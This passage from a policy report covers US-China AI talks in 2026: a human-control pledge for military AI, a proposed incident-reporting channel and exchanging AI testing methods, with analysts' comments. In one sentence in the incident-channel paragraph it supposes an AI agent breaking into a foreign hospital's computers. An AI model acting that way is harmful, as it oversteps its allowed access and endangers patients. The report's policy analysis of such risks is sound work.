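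The summit took place in Shenzhen the following week. On his return, Bessent told CNBC about a different agreement, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the American lead was the best defence against them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that even the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". As of late November 2026, no published text commits the two countries to exchange testing practice, and a treaty with a collective halt is much further off.

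The incident channel may also help with testing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects technical staff would have to run the channel, possibly within the existing safety institutions. To agree on that threshold, the two governments would have to decide together what counts as serious, which the drafters of a halt trigger would also have to do. The channel would share the basic weakness of outbreak reporting, since the country where an incident starts decides whether to report it. But if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers abroad, it leaves evidence there that the home government can't withhold.

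Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence. An exchange of testing methods would fit within that limit, because neither side would have to show the other a model. The two countries could start with why the same model gets different scores from different testers, a question that took three friendly institutes several weeks to settle in 2024.
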